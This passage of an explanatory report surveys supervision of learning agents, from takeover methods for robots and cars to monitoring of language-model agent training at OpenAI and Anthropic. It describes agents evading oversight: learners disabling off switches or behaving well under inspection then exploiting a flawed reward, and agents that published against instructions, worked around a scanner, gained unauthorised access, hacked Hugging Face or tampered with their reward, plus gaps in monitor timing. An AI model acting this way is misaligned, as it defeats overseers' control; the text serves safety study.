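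The study compared three ways of deciding when the teacher should give advice. In the first, the teacher watched continuously and corrected the learner's mistakes in important states. In the second, the learner asked for advice in states that seemed important, uncertain or unfamiliar. In the third, the learner used one of these three criteria to call for the teacher's attention, and the teacher decided whether the state warranted advice. Once it gave advice, the teacher kept watching until the learner no longer needed help.

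Help started by the teacher worked better than help started by the learner. After 200 episodes of training with the teacher, learners that received corrections in important states averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best method. The teacher could recognise a state in which a wrong turn meant being eaten, while the learner's own estimates were still poor. But this took far more watching. The hours in the table assume that a person would need 0.8 seconds per state, as in Pong:

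| Who starts the help | States the teacher had to assess | Hours of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 72,382 | 16.1 |
| Learner and teacher jointly | 64,711 | 14.4 |
| Learner (most demanding method) | 6,359 | 1.4 |

The joint figure is for learners that called the teacher whenever a state seemed important. They scored as well as learners under continuous watch, and the teacher assessed about 11% fewer states. The reduction is modest because the learners called on about half of their steps. Teaching also lasted 140 episodes, compared with 50 or 90 under continuous watch (Amir and colleagues give both figures).

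The joint method saved much more attention when the learner was already fairly good, which is also when a human supervisor would have the least to do. When the learner had first trained alone for 300 episodes, the method spared the teacher from watching about 92,000 states, compared with 7,700 after 100 episodes. At 0.8 seconds per state, the larger saving is more than 20 hours of watching, and the teaching lasted only ten episodes longer than under continuous watch.

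Results depended heavily on which signal the learner used to decide when to call the teacher. When it called in states it judged important, it raised many false alarms, which the teacher could filter out, but it missed few important states. Calling at random on half of the steps gave worse results and took more of the teacher's attention. Calling when the learner was uncertain or the state was unfamiliar gave even worse results, because these signals often missed important states.

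This seems to conflict with García and Fernández's experiments, in which learners stayed safe by asking in unfamiliar states, but the tasks differ. Their helicopter learner began from a safe teacher and was most at risk in unfamiliar states, while Pac-Man can meet a ghost even in a corridor it knows well. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful where few mistakes are irreversible.

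It is less clear whether the joint method would suit a person. The program could start and stop monitoring thousands of times without difficulty, whereas a person has to work out what is happening each time. Amir and colleagues note that the right measure depends on the setting. Someone in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the number of states she has to assess matters most. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot cares more about how long the session lasts, and the joint method did worse on that measure.

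It also leaves the learner to raise the alarm, and on a real machine a missed call could be the last one.

### Showing the teacher where the learner is heading

Even an attentive teacher has to predict what the learner will do next. In the driving simulator used in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a line of dots showed the supervisor where the car would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its proposed action. The dots were green if the path was safe and red if it led to a collision, so the supervisor could take over with a game controller before the car crashed.

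The learner had no access to a reward and learned by imitating the supervisor, so this was not strictly reinforcement learning. The system also applied each correction to the next few predicted states. It trained the learner on preferences for those states, on the assumption that the supervisor would have preferred her action to the learner's there too.

With a real person supervising 10,000 steps of training, the results were:

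| Method | Steps under human control | Success when driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 49% | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 32% | 45% |

Proxy Value Propagation, Peng and colleagues' takeover method, gives the supervisor no forecast. Training with the new method took 12 minutes, so these figures provide little evidence about attention over a long shift.

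The display may explain only part of the improvement. In a separate test with a program as the supervisor, Cai and colleagues removed the training on predicted states, and success fell from 81% to 42%. That difference came from how the learner used the corrections, since a program doesn't benefit from the display's coloured dots. They also write that the display reduces the supervisor's mental burden, but they counted takeovers and did not measure that burden.

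A forecast helps only with the dangers it includes. For real roads, Cai and colleagues propose a simpler predictor that models the car's motion and assumes everyone else stands still. In simulation it worked almost as well, with a success rate of 78% instead of 81%. In Tempe, such a predictor would have treated the pedestrian as stationary at each moment, so the path could have looked clear until she was nearly in the car's lane. A one-second forecast would also have given the car too little time to brake. A longer forecast would give more warning but be less accurate, because over a longer period the car is less likely to keep repeating one action and other people are less likely to stay where they are.

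### The working conditions of a human teacher

A human supervisor can intervene only if the time between the first visible sign of danger and the point of no return is longer than the person needs to notice, decide and act. Designers should measure this reaction time late in a quiet shift, since a supervisor who expects a test will react faster. If the task is too fast and the designer can't slow it down, the supervisor has to step in much earlier or leave the immediate response to an automated controller.

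The supervisor also needs to see clearly what makes an action dangerous. For the robot on the table, this includes the edge, the robot's speed and its next action. Amir and colleagues found that learners improved more when the teacher could see their intended actions, because the teacher did not waste advice on moves that were already right. But checking those actions took more of the teacher's attention. People may find a predicted path easier to read than a list of motor commands, provided that the display also shows how reliable the prediction is.

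A supervisor's authority to act has to be clear before anything goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call the supervisor's position in air traffic control a dilemma of management by exception. A teacher faces a similar choice. Stepping in early may interrupt a harmless experiment, while waiting for more evidence leaves less time for a rescue. If an employer treats every unnecessary stop as a mistake, supervisors will tend to wait. To prevent a catastrophic action, the supervisor should be able to stop the learner without asking permission, and should not have to justify a false alarm that was reasonable at the time.

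Alerts should come early enough for the person to respond, and they should not depend only on the system that may be failing. Volvo's collision warning could have provided an independent check in Tempe. Alerts should also be rare enough that people take them seriously. If a warning is right once in 5,000 times, a sensible person will soon stop believing it. One solution is to let a controller handle the frequent, harmless alarms by braking briefly, and call the person when the danger persists or the controller has no safe response.

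Finally, supervisors need breaks. Willems and Truitt report that in earlier studies of radar and sonar monitoring, attention usually declined after a long time, such as two hours, although some researchers saw a decline much sooner. The controllers in their own study had poorer awareness in runs of only 30 minutes, so short shifts alone can't solve the problem. They also discuss Hopkin's suggestion of giving the monitor an additional task that keeps them involved. The evidence is mixed, since other studies found that reducing controllers' workload could preserve their performance. Having two people take turns also doubles the labour, and whoever takes over needs a briefing on what the learner has been doing.

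Tired supervisors may not notice that their awareness has dropped, so asking them how they feel is a poor test. A better test is to insert simulated dangers into the display at unpredictable times and count how many the person catches. This also gives the supervisor something to respond to when the learner is careful. But it takes many trials to establish a low miss rate. A person who catches all of 20 simulated dangers could still have a miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 catches in a row.

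## What the learner learns from being corrected

A supervisor who stops the robot at the edge of a drop protects it for only that step. Because the motors carried out a different action from the one the learner chose, the robot's next proposal depends on how the training system records the step. If the system records it carelessly, the robot can learn to drive toward the drop.

### One correction, recorded in different ways

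Suppose the robot is rolling towards the drop and proposes "forward", which would take it over the edge. The teacher sends "stop" to the motors instead. The robot receives a reward of 0 and comes to rest in a state whose best action has a value of 1. Its estimates for all actions in the previous state are still 0. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

If the system credits the result to "forward", because that is what the learner chose, the Q-learning update is

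$$Q(s,\text{forward}) \leftarrow 0 + 0.5\,[\,0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0\,] = 0.45$$

After many such rescues the estimate approaches 0.9. If the system credits the result to "stop", the action that actually produced it, "stop" rises to 0.45 and "forward" stays at 0. The system can also treat the block as the end of the episode and give "forward" a final reward of −1:

$$Q(s,\text{forward}) \leftarrow 0 + 0.5\,[\,-1 - 0\,] = -0.5$$

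| What the system records | "Forward" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| The result, credited to "forward" | 0.45 | 0 |
| The result, credited to "stop" | 0 | 0.45 |
| A final penalty for "forward" | −0.5 | 0 |
| The result for "stop" and a final penalty for "forward" | −0.5 | 0.45 |

The learner must not get credit for the safe state that follows a penalty. If the system subtracts 1 but still counts the value of that state, the value of "forward" falls only to −0.05. If the safe state were worth 2 instead of 1, the value of "forward" would rise to 0.4, because the benefit of being rescued would outweigh the penalty. SAILR avoids this by ending the learner's data at the blocked action, and its guarantee for the unsupervised policy depends on doing so.

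Crediting "stop" is accurate, but it leaves the learner's estimate for "forward" at 0. That does no harm here, because 0 is lower than 0.45. But if the robot lost 1 point at every step, its other estimates could all be around −5. The 0 would then be the highest estimate, and the robot would propose "forward" whenever it reached that state. No update would correct the estimate as long as the teacher kept blocking the action.

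Crediting "forward" can also be correct. If the teacher will stay permanently, "forward" leads to a safe stop, and its correct value is 0.9. Oh and colleagues' theorem about safety filters likewise assumes that the filter remains after training. But if the teacher leaves, a robot that values "forward" at 0.9 will drive off the table.

A learner that has no accidents under supervision can still depend on its teacher. If a controller always halts the robot 12.5 centimetres from the drop, the robot never experiences those last 12.5 centimetres, so its estimates there are guesses. This may partly explain why Turchetta and colleagues' lunar landers failed somewhat more often on their own if they had trained with resets. Before removing a teacher, it makes sense to count how often the learner still proposes actions that the teacher would block, because the teacher may be the only reason the accident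 rate is low.

### Interruptions that the learner should ignore

Some corrections teach the learner nothing about the task. If someone halts the robot because they need the table for lunch, the robot shouldn't learn to stay away from people. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, explains that a learner that expects reward from the behaviour a person interrupts may learn to avoid the interruption, for example by disabling the stop button.

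Orseau and Armstrong wanted learners that would neither prevent nor seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines this roughly as requiring that, after arbitrarily many steps, the expected value of the learned policy is the same whether or not interruptions were allowed during training. The learner should find out how the environment works without adapting to the pattern of interruptions.

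Q-learning can meet this definition, while a similar algorithm called Sarsa may not. Sarsa's update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

where $a'$ is the action that actually comes next. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action instead, whether or not the robot takes it.

Suppose a person always halts the robot at one square, where "forward" is worth 8 and "stop" is worth 2. Moving onto the square earns a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning assigns that move a value of $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, as if nobody would intervene. Sarsa uses the action actually executed, "stop", and assigns the move a value of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If a detour is worth 4, the Sarsa robot takes it, while the Q-learning robot keeps driving onto the square. If the robot could disable the stop button on the way, Sarsa would also learn to assign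 a high value to disabling it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. Their proof covers interruptions that temporarily replace the learner's policy with a fixed one, but a supervisor may do something more complicated, such as inspecting the learner's policy before deciding what to allow.

### A general model of modified actions

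Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to almost any kind of override. They add one function to the Markov decision process,

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. At the table edge, suppose the robot's policy is "forward" 70% of the time, "left" 20% and "stop" 10%. If the teacher replaces "forward" with "stop", the executed actions are "stop" 80% of the time and "left" 20%. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it also covers a supervisor who tests the learner somewhere else first.

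Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner might get around its supervisor. It might steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it might change the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger the override, for instance by looking harmless when the supervisor inspects it. A training algorithm that favours whatever brings more reward under the supervisor's rules can produce either behaviour, even if the learner has no understanding of supervision.

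Their main experiment shows both. The learner chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. The reward function has a flaw that the learner can exploit:

- In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1.
- In reality, completing it properly earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3.
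- Aborting earns −3 in either place.

When the learner enters reality, the supervisor first runs the learner's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
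|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Empirical Sarsa updates on the next action actually executed, as in the example above. It accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it retreats to the simulation, where nobody supervises it. Virtual Sarsa instead draws the next action from the learner's own policy, and it learns to ignore the supervisor, as Q-learning does.

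Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward. They found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw in the reward afterwards. A learner that completed the task everywhere would average only 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their very low scores, because they try to exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor finds out that the reward is wrong.

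Ignoring overrides hurts a learner when they are a real feature of the world. In another test, the learner could drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earned a small reward but made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies didn't, but in a separate test those two learned to disable their off switch. Neither pair behaved well in both tests, because each algorithm either accounted for modified actions in both or ignored them in both.

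The designer can sometimes choose whether the learner avoids or ignores a modification by choosing which action the system records. If the system credits the result to the proposed action, Q-learning treats the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If the system credits the executed action, Q-learning ignores the modification, which is what one wants for an off switch. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the present state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who first runs a simulation.

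These results apply to small problems in which the learner stores a separate value for each state and action. The proof for Q-learning also requires the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A teacher who always blocks "forward" at the edge breaks that condition, however much the learner explores at random. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a teacher who reliably prevents a catastrophe, which is the case where the never-updated estimate of 0 can cause trouble.

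### Learning from a human takeover

Most takeovers in robot training are meant to teach the robot something, whereas an off switch should not affect what it learns to do. When a person takes over, the system can record what the robot proposed, what the person did and when they stepped in. Methods differ mainly in which of these they use.

HIL-SERL stores the person's actions with its other experience and learns from them with an ordinary off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the robot's own policy did not choose. In the table-edge example, this corresponds to crediting "stop" and leaving "forward" at 0. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ReF-HIL* that treating corrections only as data makes no explicit use of the person's judgement that the robot should stop what it was doing.

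Proxy Value Propagation uses both actions. Peng and colleagues train the value estimate towards +1 for the person's action $a_h$ and towards −1 for the learner's rejected action $a_n$, by minimising

$$\left(Q(s,a_h) - 1\right)^2 + \left(Q(s,a_n) + 1\right)^2$$

The method uses no task reward. Ordinary Q-learning updates with a reward of 0 propagate the labels to earlier steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a move into a state where the best action is worth 1 becomes worth 0.9, and the move before that becomes worth 0.81. When Peng and colleagues turned off this propagation on a driving task with heavy simulated traffic, the success rate fell from 86% to 22%.

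The system can't simply give the person's actions a reward of +1 and the rejected actions −1. A reward belongs to a transition, and the rejected action was never carried out, so there is no next state from which to compute its value. When Peng and colleagues used only the +1, the car learned nothing useful, because the way to collect the most reward was to drive badly so that the person would always take over.

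The main results on the driving task were:

| Method | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success when driving alone | Crashes per test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (reinforcement learning, no supervisor) | None | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| HG-DAgger (imitates the person's corrections) | 76% | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 37% | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |

The unsupervised TD3 car trained for a million steps, and the car supervised with Proxy Value Propagation trained for 40,000. They crashed about equally often per thousand steps (1.7 and 1.9 times), so the supervised car had fewer crashes in total because it learned in fewer steps. However, the TD3 car's average includes a long period late in training, when its policy had presumably improved. Driving without the person after training, the supervised car reached its destination more often than the TD3 car but crashed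 about twice as often per run, so supervision had not made it a safer driver on its own.

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for Proxy Value Propagation in the same simulator. A person was in control for 31% of the 50,000 training steps. The car crashed about 34 times in training, or 0.7 times per thousand steps, compared with 7.9 for an unsupervised learner. Driving alone, it succeeded 80% of the time and crashed 0.65 times per run. Cai and colleagues' 46% success rate came after only 10,000 training steps.

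Li and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on campus roads with their variant, which learns a spread of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The safety driver took over often at first, and again at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its route without help. It then drove a second route it had not trained on. The demonstration is useful, but it involved one vehicle and no on-road comparison with other methods.

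Peng and colleagues removed the random noise from the car's actions because supervisors found it exhausting to correct. In tests in CARLA, another driving simulator, the person controlled about half the steps with the noise, and the method succeeded only 20% of the time. Without the noise, the person controlled 28% of the steps, and the method succeeded 73% of the time. A takeover method may therefore have to give up some of the exploration that made a teacher necessary.

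Each training batch also contains equal numbers of steps from the human's data and the learner's. Otherwise, as the car improves and takeovers become rare, its own driving would make up most of each batch. Without this balancing, success in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. The penalised Pong learner forgot the forbidden zone for a similar reason.

Peng and colleagues treat any step without a takeover as one the supervisor accepts. That is reasonable if the supervisor is attentive, and they kept sessions under an hour, with at least three hours of rest between sessions. But when a tired supervisor misses a dangerous action, the system stores that action with the acceptable ones.

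As Luo and colleagues describe it, RLIF uses the takeover itself as the training signal, penalising behaviour that leads to intervention. In the example at the edge, this resembles a penalty for "forward" whatever the teacher did next, so the teacher needs only to recognise trouble, not to demonstrate a good way out of it. The weakness is that the robot learns to avoid interventions rather than danger. If the teacher is less likely to stop the robot where they can't see it clearly, it can reduce its penalties by going there. This is the first of the evasions that Langlois and Everitt describe, and here the reward directly encourages it.

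### When the correction itself is poor

All of these methods depend in some way on the person correcting the robot, but people react late, overshoot, or push the robot somewhere safe but useless. Peng and colleagues assume that the person always demonstrates a desirable action, and report that poor demonstrations damage learning. Several methods from 2026 do not make that assumption.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference: at this moment, the person's action was better than the robot's. The robot learns from the task reward as usual. In addition, its policy moves towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on the state. In states where the person took over, the system trains that strength towards

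$$\beta = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde{a})\big)$$

where $a_p$ is the person's action, $\tilde{a}$ is what the robot would do now, and $\sigma$ is a sigmoid curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the person's action is worth 0.9 and the robot's is worth 0.1, the strength is 0.69. If the robot has since found something better and the values are the other way round, it is 0.31. An old correction therefore counts for less once the robot has outgrown it. Where nobody intervened, the system trains the strength towards 0.

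Mo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks: pressing a bell from above without knocking it over, pushing a ball, and moving a sandbag that changes shape as the arm grips it. A person corrected the arm with a 3D mouse during training. The table gives the arm's success rates without human help. SiLRI imitates the person's actions to a degree that depends on how uncertain those actions are.

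| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Proxy Value Propagation (modified) | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, SiLRI and OHP-RL had practically equal success rates, 66% and 68%. When Mo and colleagues made the corrections cruder, so that the person only moved the arm away from unsafe regions instead of back towards a good path, SiLRI's rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. This is good evidence that copying a correction is a fragile way to use it when its only purpose was to prevent harm. The task reward was still essential, since the preferences alone produced a success rate of only 34% on the bell task.

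The problem is worse for humanoid robots, because a person has to match the robot's whole posture before taking control. *ROVE* (2026) divides each takeover into a period of adaptation, when the operator may hesitate or pull the hand back, and a period of recovery, when the task moves forward again. It trains a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The system deducts 1 point for each step and another 500 at the end of the adaptation period.

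What the robot learns from the fumbling depends on where that penalty falls. Suppose the operator fumbles for 30 steps and then finishes the task in another 100. If the penalty comes at the end of the fumbling, the first fumbling state is worth about −630, so the system treats it as part of the failure. If the penalty comes at takeover instead, the states just after it are worth about −130, and the system treats them as a reasonable start to a recovery.

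ROVE also estimates values optimistically, so that a state's value depends more on the good recoveries people have made from it than on the clumsy ones. For example, if a state leads equally often to outcomes worth −100 and −600, the average is −350, but an estimate that gives the better outcome nine times the weight is −150.

Over three rounds of collecting human takeovers and retraining, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which treated every human action in the same data as expert advice and copied it, did worse than a policy trained on the original demonstrations alone, even though the operators were skilled.

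The evidence that the exact position of the penalty matters is weaker. Success on the whiteboard was 65% with the original position and 50% with the penalty moved to the start of the takeover, with the other settings equal. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference is only three successes and could easily be chance.

People also react late, so it is hard to know which of the robot's actions they objected to. Luo and colleagues lower the values of up to ten actions the robot took just before each takeover, which covers up to one second at ten actions per second. This is a sensible compromise, although it may penalize some harmless actions and miss the real mistake if the person took more than a second to respond.

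Their method also learns which actions are close to something a person might do, and lets the robot look for the best one within that range. They tested whether the robot should also imitate the person within the range. On a task that required routing two cables, the robot without imitation reached 90% success after about 70 minutes and no longer needed help. With imitation, it reached 45%, and a person still controlled 11.3% of the steps. They trained each version only once, but the size of the gap suggests that having to keep copying a correction can hold a robot back.

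Across five tasks, the full method succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 0% to 17% after training with the same 20 demonstrations per task. These low rates are weak evidence of HIL-SERL's limits, since it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts in the comparisons by UniIntervene's developers and in 98% on Mo and colleagues' bell task. In each of these studies, the developers of a competing method ran HIL-SERL on their own robot, and the results probably depend heavily on the tasks and the training time. Comparisons within a single study, such as the one with cruder corrections, are more informative.

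### What changes when the teacher only watches

With passive monitoring, the proposed action and the executed action are the same, so the system can't credit an outcome to the wrong action. A robot that drives over the edge in a simulator learns what that action does, and what it learns still holds after the monitor is removed. A monitor that only keeps a log doesn't change the robot's estimates, so the robot may keep making a mistake that the reward doesn't penalise until someone acts on the log.

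Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward changes what the learner experiences without changing the action it takes. Suppose a sensor detects when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of the drop, and the system subtracts 1 from the reward each time. If the sensor covers the whole edge, the robot will learn to keep away from it. But if the sensor misses the last 20 centimetres of the table, the robot can avoid the penalty just as well by driving close to the drop there. Either way, the log will show fewer close calls, whether or not the robot has become safer. This is one reason to keep monitors out of the reward when training language models.

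## Supervising the training of language-model agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as instructions to use tools, for example to run code or fetch a web page. To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers give it tasks, let it make many attempts in parallel and score the results with another program, called the grader. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely.

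The smallest action is a single token, but a token has no effect outside the transcript, so a tool call is a more useful unit for a supervisor. The call the model writes is the proposed action, and the call the surrounding program runs is the executed action. A supervisor between the two can refuse a call before it runs.

Most bad tool calls during training do as little harm as a simulated robot's fall, because they run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that developers can delete and rebuild. But if a call reaches a real system outside the sandbox, a reset can't undo a public post or an intrusion into someone else's servers. The harm is then often irreversible as soon as the call runs.

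People can't watch all these calls. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work in five months. These agents were in use, not in training, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. Even ten million records would be about 67,000 a day, and if each took a minute to read, about 140 people would have to read for eight hours a day.

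### What a supervisor can stop, and by when

Automated monitors therefore do most of the watching, and what matters is what happens when one of them detects a problem.

| What the supervisor can do | What this changes | When it must happen to prevent outside harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a tool call | That call | Before the call runs |
| Stop one run | The rest of that attempt | Before the attempt's first harmful call |
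| Halt all training | Every attempt that might repeat the problem | Before another attempt makes a harmful call |
| Alert a person | Nothing until the person acts | Early enough for the person to read, decide and stop the run |
| Keep a record | Later training and repairs | Too late for this harm, whatever the speed |

Refusing a tool call has the strictest deadline, but it is usually easy to meet because most calls can wait a couple of seconds for a check. Judging the call is harder, because a single call can start a program that works for hours. Stopping a run therefore has to include stopping everything it has started.

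OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

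If the second half-hour starts only when the alert goes out, the agent may have a full hour to act. At one tool call every ten seconds, it could make 360 more calls. An hour's delay may be short enough for an agent that takes days to work towards something harmful, but it is far too long when one call does the harm. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in August OpenAI still left the decision to pause to its teams. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

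Stopping one run is not enough when many runs share the same weakness, because the others continue. Agents may also affect each other's runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation in July.

### Judging a whole sequence of actions

A supervisor that checks one call at a time can approve every step of a plan that it would have rejected as a whole. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI had this problem with a model designed to work alone for long periods. It covers internal use and an evaluation, not training, but an agent being trained on long tasks makes the same kind of sequence of calls.

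In the evaluation, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. After about an hour of trying, the model also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the public contest had already seen and used the model's method, and six successive record-breaking entries cite the post. Stopping the run and removing the post could not undo the publication. The August alert system might not have prevented it, since an hour could have passed between the first concern and a pause.

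In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and the model then worked around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model's purpose was explicit in its comments and reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole sequence would have had clear evidence of it.

OpenAI credits the limited, monitored release with exposing these problems, though it does not report which person or program noticed each one first, or how long that took. It paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects the model bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The agent waits while the user decides, so a slow answer delays the work, whereas under the August arrangement for training, the agent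 may continue working until the teams pause it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and that every action they missed was of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it took effect. Its severity rating might have been higher if it had been based on what the command would have done. The replays were also inexact, because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is encouraging but is again the company's own observation.

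### Anthropic's classifier and its paused environments

Anthropic has a check that acts before a tool call runs. It built the check after discovering that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations. Anthropic had investigated after a disclosure by OpenAI, and it disclosed the incidents on 30 July 2026. The evaluations dated back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report that July, so some of the access may have gone unnoticed for about three months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing.

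The new classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This combines three of the powers in the table, and the agent can't act while the person reads the alert.

Anthropic also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (tasks with their tools and graders) for its unreleased models for several weeks, while it built a similar classifier for training. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that the pauses were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. The incidents that led to the pauses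 happened in evaluations, and Anthropic did not report similar harm from an agent in training.

The classifier can act in time, but only against the kinds of behaviour it can detect. Anthropic does not report its miss rate or false-alarm rate in this account. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, although models had used some mistakes in the sandboxes' configuration. This finding is the company's own and depends on the monitors' ability to detect such cases.

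Some harm from training is gradual. An agent that repeatedly earns reward by cheating may become more willing to cheat elsewhere, so a supervisor also has to watch what the model is learning. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding notes to "the reviewer" even when its task mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments.

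By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could exploit. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

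Anthropic tested how much these flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations where another model invented the results of every tool call, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that removing bad environments helps prevent such misbehavior, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and the outside systems were simulated. The company later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

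### OpenAI's pauses

The longest delay in OpenAI's case came in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This also happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

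OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and allowed the work to resume case by case (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every other use of models with tools.

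In September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, the date a Press Trust of India report gave for the incident. OpenAI responded much faster than in July, but only after the agent had reached an outside service.

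Not every delay that autumn was a response of this kind. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception and unauthorised action, but it described that model as a separate case, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

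On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", meaning a goal rather than something it had already achieved.

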